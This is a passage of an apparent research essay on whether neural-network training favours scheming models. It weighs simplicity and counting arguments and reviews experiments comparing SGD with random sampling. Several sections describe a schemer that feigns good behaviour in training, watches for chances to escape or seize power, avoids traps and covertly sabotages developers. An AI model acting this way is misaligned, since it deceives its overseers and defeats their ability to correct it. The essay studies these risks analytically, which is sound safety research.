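A more damaging objection comes from Robert Kirk, a commenter on Hubinger's talk. A schemer does well in training by doing exactly what the developers want, so its world model must already contain a description of what they want. An aligned model with the same world model doesn't need a second copy, because its goal can be a short pointer to that description. Kirk also doubts that making a goal long-term is always simple. A goal such as "start wrapping up the task" makes sense only near the end of a task.

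The planner may not be the same size in both models either. Hubinger says a schemer can work out from its general knowledge that it should behave well, so this reasoning takes time but no extra parameters. Carlsmith thinks it might take extra parameters, especially if a model's goals and skills are mixed together rather than separate.

### Which kind of simplicity?

Carlsmith distinguishes three things people may mean by "simple", including re-writing simplicity and parameter simplicity. Re-writing simplicity depends on how much code it would take to write a network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Hubinger uses this sense in his formula. Parameter simplicity depends on how many of its parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

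Trivial simplicity is another name for high prior probability. Suppose a thousand people live in a town, half of them men, and each is equally likely to be the murderer. It takes one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man, and more to establish that the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog. The first claim is simpler in this sense only because it is more probable, so arguing that it is probable because it is simple would be circular.

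Hubinger first estimated that it takes fewer bits to pick out the Pascals than the Luthers. That estimate used trivial simplicity, under which a large class of models takes few bits to pick out, however complicated each model in it may be.

The truth-table measurements come closest to re-writing simplicity, since a Lempel-Ziv score measures how briefly one can rewrite a function's outputs. The score doesn't depend on how many weights the network uses. It also applies to the outputs rather than the algorithm that produces them, so a preference for low scores is not a preference for goals that can be stated briefly.

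Belrose and Pope also object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "has a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things", then it just means "likely", and our intuitions about which goals are simple are not evidence about which goals training selects. If it means something else, someone has to show that training favours that kind of simplicity.

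Arguments from simplicity also need particular care when they are about goals. A bias toward simple functions helps a network predict the world because many real patterns are simple. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that this doesn't explain why a network would be biased toward simple goals, since (leaving aside some views in moral philosophy) there is no true goal for it to discover. If networks do have that bias, it is a side effect of something else.

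### A million parameters, or fifty

How much could a schemer save by having a simpler goal? Carlsmith makes two estimates for a model with a trillion parameters.

The first is for a model that has to store the whole concept it is aiming at, such as honesty. He assumes that at most 1% of the parameters go to concepts this complex and that the model knows at least 10,000 of them. (A large dictionary has about 500,000 words.) Each concept then takes at most about

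$$\frac{10^{12}\times 0.01}{10{,}000}=10^{6}$$

parameters. Strictly, this is a limit on the average concept, and honesty might take more than the average. If the simplest scheming goal took only one parameter, a schemer would save 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the model.

But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, to know when its developers expect it to be honest. Carlsmith's second estimate therefore covers only the added complexity of pointing to a concept the model already has. His example is pleasure and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who understands both doesn't obviously need more brain to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

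Pointers could still differ in length if the model stored its concepts in something like a numbered list, with simpler concepts nearer the top. Carlsmith imagines that the developers' intended goal is at position 12,634 and that some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. The number 12,634 has 14 binary digits and 100 has 7, so the schemer's pointer is at least 7 bits shorter.

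For an upper limit, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient labelling needs at most 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has a label of about average length and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters. This is one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters, and he concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

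### What would fifty bits mean?

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why training would favour simple models. Carlsmith considers two possible reasons. The one he finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work, which raises the model's reward. If so, the advantage should be compared with the model's total capacity, and 50 parameters in a trillion would hardly affect its reward.

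The other is that networks are biased toward simplicity even before they learn anything, as the Oxford experiments suggest. The size of the model then makes no difference. Suppose an aligned model has a complexity of C + 50 bits and a schemer has a complexity of C bits, and that each extra bit halves the prior probability:

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{aligned})}=\frac{2^{-C}}{2^{-(C+50)}}=2^{50}\approx 10^{15}$$

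C cancels whatever its value. If both models fit the training data equally well, the odds stay at about a quadrillion to one after training. Under the weaker bias described earlier, where each bit divides the probability by about 1.6, the odds are about ten billion to one.

| Bits saved by the schemer | Share of a trillion parameters, at one bit each | Odds for the schemer if each bit halves the probability |
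|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 128 to 1 |
| 50 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 999,999 | 10⁻⁶ | about 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ to 1 |

Carlsmith's comparison with total capacity therefore doesn't settle the matter. Hubinger measures the problem in bits for this reason. When a commenter on the talk asked about doubling or quadrupling the pressure against deception, Hubinger answered that this amounted to only one or two bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap between deceptive and non-deceptive models were that small in either direction.

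The table doesn't show that schemers are likely, though, because the bits in Carlsmith's estimate are digits in an imagined label. The bits that matter are halvings of probability in the network's own prior, and a parameter can add more or less than one of these. If a weight only has to be positive, half of all random draws qualify, so it adds one bit. If it has to fall in a narrow range that contains a thousandth of the distribution, it adds about ten. But if the same mechanism would work in any of a thousand places in the network, the total falls by about ten bits.

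How simple a goal is also depends on the language used to describe it. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a reader imagined giving AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, a goal drawn at random, with goals that have shorter descriptions more likely to be drawn. The reader would have bet at 999,999 to 1 that such an agent wouldn't want to spend its time making anime catgirls. The post's author mostly agreed but suspected that the question had no definite answer, because there is no privileged language for describing goals.

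We can easily construct a language that reverses the result. For example, the single digit 1 could mean "follow the developers' instructions", and the description of every other goal could begin with 0. Following instructions would then take one bit to describe, and no goal would have a shorter description. This language would be a strange choice for a neutral measure of simplicity. But a network that has spent much of its training on following instructions might well develop a similar internal language, in which the developers' goal is among the easiest to specify.

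### Would a schemer want hydrogen?

Carlsmith tests the simplicity argument by asking which goals it predicts. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that knows a lot of physics. If training strongly favours simple goals, schemers benefit from this, and the route training takes doesn't matter, then a model trained to collect gold coins should end up scheming to maximize hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical. Most stories about schemers give them goals related to their training, such as getting gold things for all time.

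This objection holds if training always finds the single simplest goal, but a prior that halves with each bit doesn't imply that. There are just under 2⁵⁰ strings of between 1 and 49 binary digits. If each string names a goal that would motivate scheming, and a goal's probability halves with each digit in its name, then each of the 49 lengths gets the same total probability, about 2%, as with the complexity levels of Boolean functions. A goal with a one-digit name gets only about 1%. Hydrogen would be the most likely goal or close to it, but the schemer would almost certainly want something else.

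The objection still applies in a different form. About half of the probability belongs to goals with names of 25 digits or more, and nothing in the calculation connects them to what happened in training. So the prediction is now a more or less arbitrary goal instead of hydrogen, which is hardly more plausible. The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of getting the coin had learned a goal closely related to its training. But it wasn't a schemer, and a non-schemer's goal has to fit the training examples, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what a schemer would want.

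Concepts that come up often in training may be simpler for the model to use as goals, as Carlsmith accepts. But the developers' intended goal and the reward itself also come up constantly in training, so they would get the same benefit.

Carlsmith also argues that if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model whose goal isn't yet the simplest can't protect it by behaving well, so it has less reason to scheme. Hubinger answered that the model could reason that it might be the kind of model training favours, and so should make sure that it also scores well. Carlsmith isn't persuaded, because a model that can tell that its goal is too complicated already knows that training doesn't favour it.

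Steven Byrnes commented on Belrose and Pope's essay that counting and simplicity are two views of one prior. We can illustrate this with numbers from the same list of names. Suppose the only aligned goal has a 49-digit name. The odds favour scheming by about 280 trillion to 1 if we count only the simplest scheming goal, and by about 28 quadrillion to 1 if we count them all. All the scheming goals together contribute only about a hundred times as much as the simplest one, so Hubinger's shortcut of comparing the simplest goal of each kind works reasonably well here.

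Byrnes also suggests that if training did pick the one simplest goal, it might be something like "blackness", which would obviously be a terrible goal for a powerful AI. Another reader adds that, in general, simplicity doesn't solve the alignment problem, because the simplest way to generalize might not be the one people want.

Hubinger gives a more down-to-earth example. Suppose a network learns to tell apart two classes of objects, one always blue with one shape and the other always red with another shape. When someone swaps the colours, the network goes by colour and ignores shape. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape are both short rules that fit the training examples perfectly, so a preference for short rules wouldn't have helped developers who cared about shape.

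### Schemers in the shortest programs

The most extreme simplicity argument for scheming comes from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every program that reproduces the data so far and gives shorter programs exponentially more weight. It puts no limit on how long a program may run. One very short program might simulate a universe with simple physical laws until intelligent beings evolve in it. If those beings worked out that someone was using the program to make predictions, they could give correct answers for a while to influence that person's world later. The program with the most weight could then contain schemers.

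Belrose and Pope think that Paul Christiano's speculation along these lines inspired much of the current writing about scheming. They reply that neural networks are nothing like this, because Solomonoff induction is impossible to carry out, while a network does only a limited calculation for each input, which leaves no time for a universe to evolve. Carlsmith doubts that such arguments deserve much weight, if any. The ordinary simplicity argument doesn't need them, since it assumes only a model with a planner and a goal.

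### The running cost of deception

Schemers also have to do some thinking that other models don't. Carlsmith describes three kinds. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to keep checking whether this is a good moment to escape or seize power, without falling for traps. And if it secretly sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. (This last kind is optional.)

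He compares the checking to life in a surveillance state where the police constantly try to trick people into breaking the law. A schemer that checks too little may get caught, and one that checks too much has less capacity for its task and may do worse in training. A schemer that waits too long may help its developers make AI safer before it gets a chance to act.

The argument against schemers is then that training favours models that use less computation. Hubinger accepts that this preference, called a speed prior, disfavours schemers, but he doesn't think it will prevent them. He cites an experiment with language models of different widths on a translation task, in which the smallest models that could fit the training data perfectly made the worst predictions on new data. He infers that a strong preference for less computation makes models worse, so developers will move away from it.

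This evidence bears only indirectly on scheming, because a wider network does more calculations side by side, while a schemer's extra reasoning mostly needs more steps one after another. Hubinger also notes that speed is usually a hard limit in machine learning. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same time whether or not it uses all of them, so ten layers of scheming carry no penalty unless the task needs those layers too.

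Carlsmith tries to compare the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters a simpler goal saves, using a hypothetical network of 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters by his first estimate. He thinks it would be strange if that saving outweighed the extra computation, which is a thousand times larger as a percentage, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

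The two percentages are shares of different things, so a thousandfold gap between them doesn't show which matters more. One way to put both on the same scale is to suppose that training weighs models as a Bayesian would. Let the schemer be simpler by k bits, and let its extra reasoning make its predictions worse by an average of d bits on each of N training examples. The odds in favour of the schemer are then

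$$\frac{P(\text{schemer}\mid S)}{P(\text{aligned}\mid S)}=2^{\,k-Nd}$$

A schemer's simplicity advantage counts only once, but any extra loss from deception adds up over every training example. With a trillion examples, an average extra loss of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per example is enough to cancel a 50-bit advantage. No benchmark could detect a difference this small. But if the schemer's extra reasoning uses only otherwise unused capacity, there is no extra loss and the 50-bit advantage remains.

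Real training is probably less sensitive than this formula. Carlsmith says that other factors, such as when developers stop training, could easily outweigh both effects. His best guess is that the extra reasoning counts against schemers more than their simpler goals count in their favour, but he doesn't consider either argument very strong.

A schemer might avoid some repeated reasoning by working out once that it should do well in training and then storing that conclusion. Carlsmith notes that the stored conclusion would take up parameters, as a goal does. Once the conclusion reliably produced good behaviour, training might fix it in place and remove the goal that had led to it, and the model would stop being a schemer. While it remained a schemer, it would still have to check for chances to escape.

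Carlsmith also wonders whether caring about a task for its own sake helps someone do it well. He compares two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get money to make paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the first to be the better bricklayer, but he puts little weight on the analogy.

Developers can also make deception harder, for example by giving models less time or making them plan in writing. When a model writes out its reasoning, a preference for short answers discourages unnecessary thinking. Hubinger expects this to prevent deception on easy inputs, which don't require complicated reasoning, but not necessarily on hard ones.

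### Sudden turns and smooth functions

Belrose and Pope give two reasons to think that the actual biases of neural networks disfavour scheming. The first is that deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. But this would hinder any long-term planning, including the kind that developers want. A model that can plan a month of work can probably also manage the few extra steps of reasoning that scheming takes, and a model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps than it has layers.

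The second reason is the bias toward low-frequency functions. A schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape, while an aligned model keeps behaving as before, so the aligned model looks like the smoother function.

We can check this in the frozen-bit example, a very small case in which the intended rule copies the first bit, a, and ignores the last bit, b. For each rule, we can count how many of the seven input bits would change the output if flipped, and average that count over all inputs.

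| Rule | Output when b = 1 | Average number of bits that change the output | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the last bit | a | 1 | 1 |
| Switch to 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invert | not a | 2 | 2 |

Inverting the answer is clearly less smooth than ignoring b. But the rules that switch to a constant are as smooth as the intended one, because their output sometimes changes with b but no longer depends on a once b is 1. Degree, which Abbe and colleagues found to predict how networks treat a frozen bit, favours the intended rule. So even if networks prefer smooth functions, we can't tell which rule they favour here until we specify how to measure smoothness.

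It is also unclear what counts as a small change for a language model. Adding the word "not" to a question barely alters the text but can reverse the right answer, and a useful model has to respond to it. Training can therefore teach a network to make sharp distinctions when the examples require them. The low-frequency bias is a reason to doubt that training will add sharp distinctions the examples don't require, such as a schemer's decision to turn on people. But a planner that already responds sharply to new opportunities when it pursues ordinary goals may not need a separate mechanism for turning on people.

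Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits can output a constant on everything outside the training set, which is very simple, whereas a network that generalizes has to do something complicated there. By this reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit, but it doesn't.

The parody leaves out the information needed to tell the training inputs apart from the rest. Suppose a network copies the first bit on 64 training inputs scattered among the 128 and outputs 0 on all the others. Its description has to specify which of the 64 inputs that begin with 1 were in the training set. If about half of them were, in no particular pattern, this takes about 61 bits. Copying the first bit on every input is far simpler, so a preference for simplicity does predict generalization.

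Almost no extra description is needed when a single bit marks everything outside the training set, as in the frozen-bit example. A schemer is closer to this case because it doesn't need a list of its training examples. It can rely on its general understanding of when its developers could still correct it. A capable aligned model would also have this understanding, so a schemer might need very little extra description to use it.

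## Does gradient descent keep the random network's preferences?

A prior that favours aligned models, or schemers, matters only if training preserves it. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that it roughly does. Researchers have since tested this by comparing ordinary training with drawing random weights until some fit the training data, a method that adds no bias of its own.

### Keeping the networks that fit

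The perceptron with a threshold is small enough to train by Bayesian sampling. We draw its two weights and threshold at random from the cube, and discard the draw unless the network outputs 0 for all three training inputs, 00, 01 and 10. About 29% of draws pass (14 out of 48), so finding one takes about 3.4 draws on average. Of the networks that pass, 13 in 14 compute "always 0" and the rest compute AND, exactly as in the posterior.

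Gradient descent instead takes one random starting point, which probably doesn't fit, and moves it until it does. The probability that it ends with the function f is

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f\mid S)=\int \Pr(\text{training from }\theta\text{ on }S\text{ ends at }f)\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The posterior probability of a function f depends on how much of weight space computes f. The probability that gradient descent finds f could be very different, because it depends on how much of weight space leads to f during training. For example, f might occupy a tiny region at the bottom of a wide valley, so that training reaches it from many starting points.

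*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* gives an informal reason to expect training to favor the same functions that random initialization does. If some functions occupy many orders of magnitude more parameter space than others, training would have to be extremely biased toward the smaller ones to cancel the difference. The paper compares this to the evolution of RNA molecules, in which evolution tends to find the shapes that the most genetic sequences produce, because it comes across them first.

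### A million training runs

The main experiment in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images, stopping once it got all of them right, and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They did this a million times from different random starts. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same 100 answers, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰.

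Almost no random network gets 10,000 images right, so the researchers couldn't find the posterior by drawing random weights. Instead, they used the neural network Gaussian process, which is the function prior of an infinitely wide network. They conditioned it on the training data with known mathematical methods and drew a million sets of answers from the result.

The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the random samples got 1.61% wrong. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. For each of these functions, the two methods' probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples.

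The agreement also held, though sometimes less exactly, for pictures of clothing, film reviews and ionosphere measurements. It held for convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, and for LSTMs, which read text in sequence. Four popular variants of SGD gave broadly similar results.

There were also clear differences. Increasing the number of images used in each training step from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making each step four times as large then lowered it to 2.14%. Neither change affects the prior, so these differences come from the training method.

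The two methods no longer matched when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. Trained networks got 13.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the random samples. The functions that both methods found still held 99.3% of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3% under training. The researchers think this is probably because only complicated functions fit such data, and the prior doesn't favour any of them strongly enough to outweigh the other influences on training.

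If the prior favoured schemers over aligned models, or the reverse, by a factor of 10¹⁵, training would probably have trouble reversing that preference. If the factor were only a hundred, training details such as the number of examples per step might matter as much as the prior.

Mingard and colleagues later found a similar match in their seven-bit networks. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by a measure of how well functions at that level fit the training examples. The product predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both the ordinary network and the chaotic one that overfitted.

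### Training by guessing

Real networks are not infinitely wide, so the Gaussian process might not describe their posterior accurately. Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided this problem in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) by training networks of ordinary width through guessing. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network got all the training images right.

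The networks had over 10,000 weights and sorted images into two classes. Chiang and colleagues used only 2 to 32 training images, because each additional image makes a successful guess rarer. If each guess had an even chance of classifying any one image correctly, fitting all 32 would take about four billion guesses. Networks of this size can fit the training images and still get every test image wrong, yet the guessed networks generalized surprisingly well. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well fill a much larger volume than those that don't.

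They reported that guessing did about as well as SGD, but only when they compared networks with similar losses. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and it can keep falling after every answer is right. Most guessed networks had higher losses than trained ones, and the researchers acknowledged that SGD would do much better without matching the losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more serious problem with starting from weights between −1 and 1, which are much larger than engineers normally use. Large weights produce extreme outputs, so as soon as the network gets every training image right, the loss is almost zero and SGD nearly stops changing the weights. Guessing is unaffected, because scaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

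A repeat of the comparison used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guessed networks got 82.8% of test images right on average, and SGD got 83.6% with the oversized starting weights. With standard starting weights, SGD got 96.3%, making less than a quarter as many mistakes as guessing. The two methods had seemed to agree because the oversized weights made SGD less accurate.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guessing, which already fitted every training image. The extra training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them. If SGD preserved the posterior, their average accuracy would have stayed the same. The networks that generalize best must therefore take up only a small part of the space that fits these 16 images, yet SGD finds them.

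Wider networks generalized better after SGD but not after guessing, so the improvement came from SGD. But adding layers made guessed networks generalize worse, and trained networks either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

### More data, smaller gap

The Oxford experiment used 10,000 training images and Peleg and Hein used 16, which may explain why they reached such different conclusions. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested training sets between those sizes. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, and the smallest network had about 76,000 weights. There were far too many combinations to find a good one by guessing, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from physics.

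The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favours moves toward combinations with low estimates, and it raises a combination's estimate each time it lands there. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show the relative number of weight settings with each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

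The table gives the smallest network's test accuracy at recognizing the ten digits. "Gradient descent" uses all the training images at each step, and SGD uses a few at a time.

| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. This fits their summary of a 2026 study in which Yang and colleagues used larger training sets. Yang and colleagues found that typical random networks with low training loss often generalized as well as networks trained with SGD, or better, although in one case the effect disappeared in very wide networks.

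The trend is less clear than the table suggests. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead over random networks grew in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100%. The random network in the table made 1.7 times as many mistakes as SGD with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. That ratio rose for all three networks on digits and fell for all three on pictures of clothing. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) also calls the volume hypothesis an open question for wide and deep networks.

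*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) helps explain why data would matter. It describes solutions that generalize well but have small volumes, which makes them hard to find when there is little data. With more data, their volumes become large relative to those of other solutions. We would expect this from the posterior, since each new example rules out wrong functions that fit the earlier examples.

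New training examples remove only the functions that get those examples wrong. Ordinary training may contain no examples of what a model does when it has a real chance to seize power. For that behavior, a huge training set could resemble a very small one, and SGD and random sampling differ most when training sets are small.

### Networks trained to fail

The "poisoned" networks that Belrose and Pope discuss come from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. To make one, the researchers changed what training minimizes to

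$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{train}}+\beta\,L_{\text{poison}}$$

The first term is low when the network classifies the training images correctly, the second is low when it misclassifies a separate set of images, and β sets the balance between them. On photographs of house numbers, a normal network and a poisoned one both classified every training image correctly, but the normal one scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%.

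To see why ordinary training avoids such bad solutions, Huang and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights in random directions before the training loss rose above a cutoff. They could move less far from the poisoned solutions. Even a slight difference in width makes a vast difference in volume when there are many weights. With 270,000 weights, about as many as one of their networks had, a region that is 10% narrower in every direction has a volume smaller by a factor of

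$$0.9^{270{,}000}\approx 10^{-12{,}354}$$

However, this compares the region around one bad solution with the region around one good one. The total volume also depends on how many such regions there are, just as the odds for N complex variants depend on N. Guessing samples all the regions at once, so it avoids this problem. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, the guessed networks averaged about 83% accuracy, far above the 50% expected by chance. Terrible solutions therefore took up little of the total space, and so did excellent ones.

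Belrose studied these networks again in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025), which estimated a network's "local volume", the probability that random initialization lands in the region around it where networks behave almost identically. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate was one in 10 to the power 360 million. A poisoned image classifier had a smaller local volume than a normal one, even when measured on training images where the two behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope such measurements could eventually help detect scheming.

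The estimates are very uncertain. The simplest version of the method is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their improved version comes to the truth. They think it "likely false" that training real networks samples exactly from the posterior. They find it more reasonable that the chance of training ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior probability, even if training favours some points within it.

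Unlike a schemer, a poisoned network also has to get many otherwise ordinary images wrong. Specifying those errors takes a lot of extra information, which probably reduces the network's volume. A schemer's bad behaviour could follow from a single goal and a general understanding of its situation, so the small volume of poisoned networks is better evidence against memorized misbehaviour than against scheming.

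### Does the route matter?

An exact Bayesian sampler has no path dependence. After training on two sets of examples, the posterior contains the functions that fit both, in their prior proportions, whichever set came first. The close match in the Oxford experiments is therefore evidence that path dependence is low, at least for image labels. But low path dependence doesn't imply Bayesian sampling. For example, with standard starting weights, Peleg and Hein's networks consistently reached better solutions than random sampling finds.

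The starting point of training can affect which solution SGD finds. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* used randomly assigned labels to construct a starting point from which SGD can fit the real training data perfectly and still generalize poorly. A later replication reproduced the paper's core claims. Developers would not choose this starting point, but they do train language models in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) found that random changes to the weights of large pretrained models often improve them at particular tasks, while good solutions are extremely rare around untrained weights.

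Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) take a position between the two extremes in *Almost Bayesian*. They treat the late stages of SGD as something like a fluid spreading through porous rock. They argue that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a modified posterior, which weights the data differently from ordinary Bayesian updating and accounts for some regions of parameter space being harder to reach than others.

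Path dependence determines which arguments about scheming are relevant. If it is low, we can compare finished models by how simple they are, how many of each kind there are and how well they score. If it is high, we also need to know what a model learns first and which changes training can then easily make. Carlsmith's two arguments about how a model changes during training both depend on these details.

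In the first case, the model develops a long-term goal before it understands its training. A model trained to collect gold coins might come to want gold for all time, because goals don't automatically have a time limit. Once the model understands its training and behaves well to protect this goal, its score no longer does much to push SGD toward changing the goal. But before the model understands its situation, it has no reason to hide what it wants, so developers have a chance to find the long-term goal and train it away.

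In the other argument, the understanding comes first. Replacing the model's current goal with the developers' intended goal might take a large change, and one of the many long-term goals that would motivate good behaviour might be closer. But SGD moves in small steps, and Carlsmith points out that a partial change toward a long-term goal may not improve the score. A non-scheming goal, such as wanting the reward itself, might also be closer.

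If SGD sampled goals in proportion to the posterior, neither story would change the probability of scheming, because the prior and the data would already fix it. Each story would only describe one way for a model to reach that outcome. The experiment with random labels suggests that the stories would matter more when no function that fits the data has a much higher prior probability than the others, since training departed furthest from the posterior in that case.

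### What a hundred test images can hide

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* treats two networks as the same if they agree on 100 test images (50 in some experiments). If two networks differ on a fraction p of all images, the chance that they agree on every image in a random test set of n images is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of images on which they differ | Chance of no difference in 100 images | Chance of no difference in 10,000 images |
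|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

A larger test set would help detect uncommon differences, but not behaviour that appears only in kinds of situations the test set leaves out. A schemer's first real opportunity to escape would probably be one of those situations.

Each "function" in the experiment is therefore a large group of functions that agree on the test images. In a similar experiment on AI agents, one such group could contain both aligned models and schemers. Random sampling might produce 999 aligned models from this group for every schemer, while SGD produced equal numbers. If both methods produced members of the group equally often, the experiment would still show perfect agreement. There is no evidence that SGD does anything like this, but this kind of comparison couldn't detect it.

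Even the smallest differences that the experiment can detect may be too large for predicting which goals training selects. A factor of ten is small compared with the 30 orders of magnitude between the most likely functions and the average one, but it could turn a 1% chance of scheming into a 10% chance.

Small differences between SGD and random sampling can also accumulate. In the experiments, mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a long list of answers is roughly the product of the probabilities of its parts. If the probabilities under the two methods differed by a factor of two on each batch of 100 images, always in the same direction, they would differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over 10,000 images. The two methods could therefore have almost the same average error but give a particular complete function very different probabilities.

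The researchers could check the seven-bit networks on all 128 possible inputs, so no inputs were hidden. But the test inputs were scattered among the training inputs. A more relevant test would hold one input bit fixed during training, then check whether SGD and random sampling still agree on the half of the inputs that training never covered.

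## Do results on seven-bit inputs carry over to large language models?

The Oxford researchers could check a seven-bit network on every possible input. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so nobody can write out the model's function or calculate its Lempel-Ziv score. Language models also differ from the Boolean networks in their abilities, design and training.

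### Below one in a hundred million

Random sampling measured only the most probable Boolean functions. Mingard and colleagues say a function's probability, P(f), varies over about 38 orders of magnitude, and their 10⁸ draws covered about eight of them. If a function never appears in that many draws, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Random initialization is much less likely to produce a useful language model than the functions studied on seven-bit inputs. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance at one in 10 to the power 360 million for Pythia 31M, which is tiny by current standards. That figure covers only the region around one trained network. Other weight settings would work just as well, so the chance of drawing some equally good model is higher, though nobody knows by how much. When Gan and Isola tried random guessing on untrained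 language models, accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle stayed near zero at every size they tested.

Extending the trend from the Boolean experiments wouldn't help, because if the exponent is around 360 million, an error of one part in a million in that exponent changes the probability by 360 orders of magnitude.

Counting trained networks has a similar limit. Each estimate in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* used between 10,000 and a million training runs, so it could easily miss an outcome that occurs once in ten million runs. Developers of large language models can afford only a few full runs.

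### Comparing two rare kinds of network

To find out whether training will produce a schemer, we don't need to know how rare schemers are among all random networks. We need to know how common they are among networks that fit the training data and are capable of planning and deception. If C is the set of such networks, then

$$P(\text{schemer}\mid C)=\frac{P(\text{schemer and } C)}{P(C)}$$

Suppose one in 10^1,000,000 random networks belongs to C. If one in 10^1,000,003 is a schemer that belongs to C, then schemers make up a thousandth of the capable networks. If one in 2 × 10^1,000,000 is, they make up half. Sampling random networks would not distinguish these cases, because no capable network would ever appear.

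The formula expresses Steven Byrnes's point that we should compare only models that can plan and deceive. The improbability of these abilities at initialization lowers the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it no longer counts against scheming. Only the extra improbability of scheming in a network that can already plan still counts, for example because scheming requires additional reasoning.

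Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates what the prior contributes to such a comparison from what training contributes. For two regions of weight space A and B,

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{d_t(A)}{d_t(B)}$$

Here μ₀ is a region's probability under random initialization, and the density d_t is the probability that the model is in that region after t steps of training, divided by μ₀. The second term is zero before training starts. If aligned models have 1,000 times the initial probability of schemers, but d_t is ten times as high for schemers, the odds after t steps are 100 to 1 in favour of an aligned model.

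Scherlis and Belrose suggest a restricted version of the volume hypothesis, in which the first term is still larger than the second at the end of training. It applies only to regions where the training loss is low throughout, since training favours a region that fits the data over one that doesn't. Nobody has measured either term for schemers and aligned models.

Wang-Landau sampling can compare the volumes of two rare kinds of network without drawing either kind by chance. Pakman and colleagues used it to compare networks that fit every training image but differ in test accuracy. Their widest network had 151,862 two-valued weights, or about 10⁴⁵⁷¹⁵ possible settings. The method finds only relative volumes, which are enough for this comparison.

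But the algorithm has to score a network at every step, and each of the parallel searches on the widest network took up to about 970 million steps. To compare schemers with aligned models this way, we would need an automatic test that a schemer couldn't pass by behaving well. Pakman and colleagues say they aren't trying to model large-scale training.

### Random transformers

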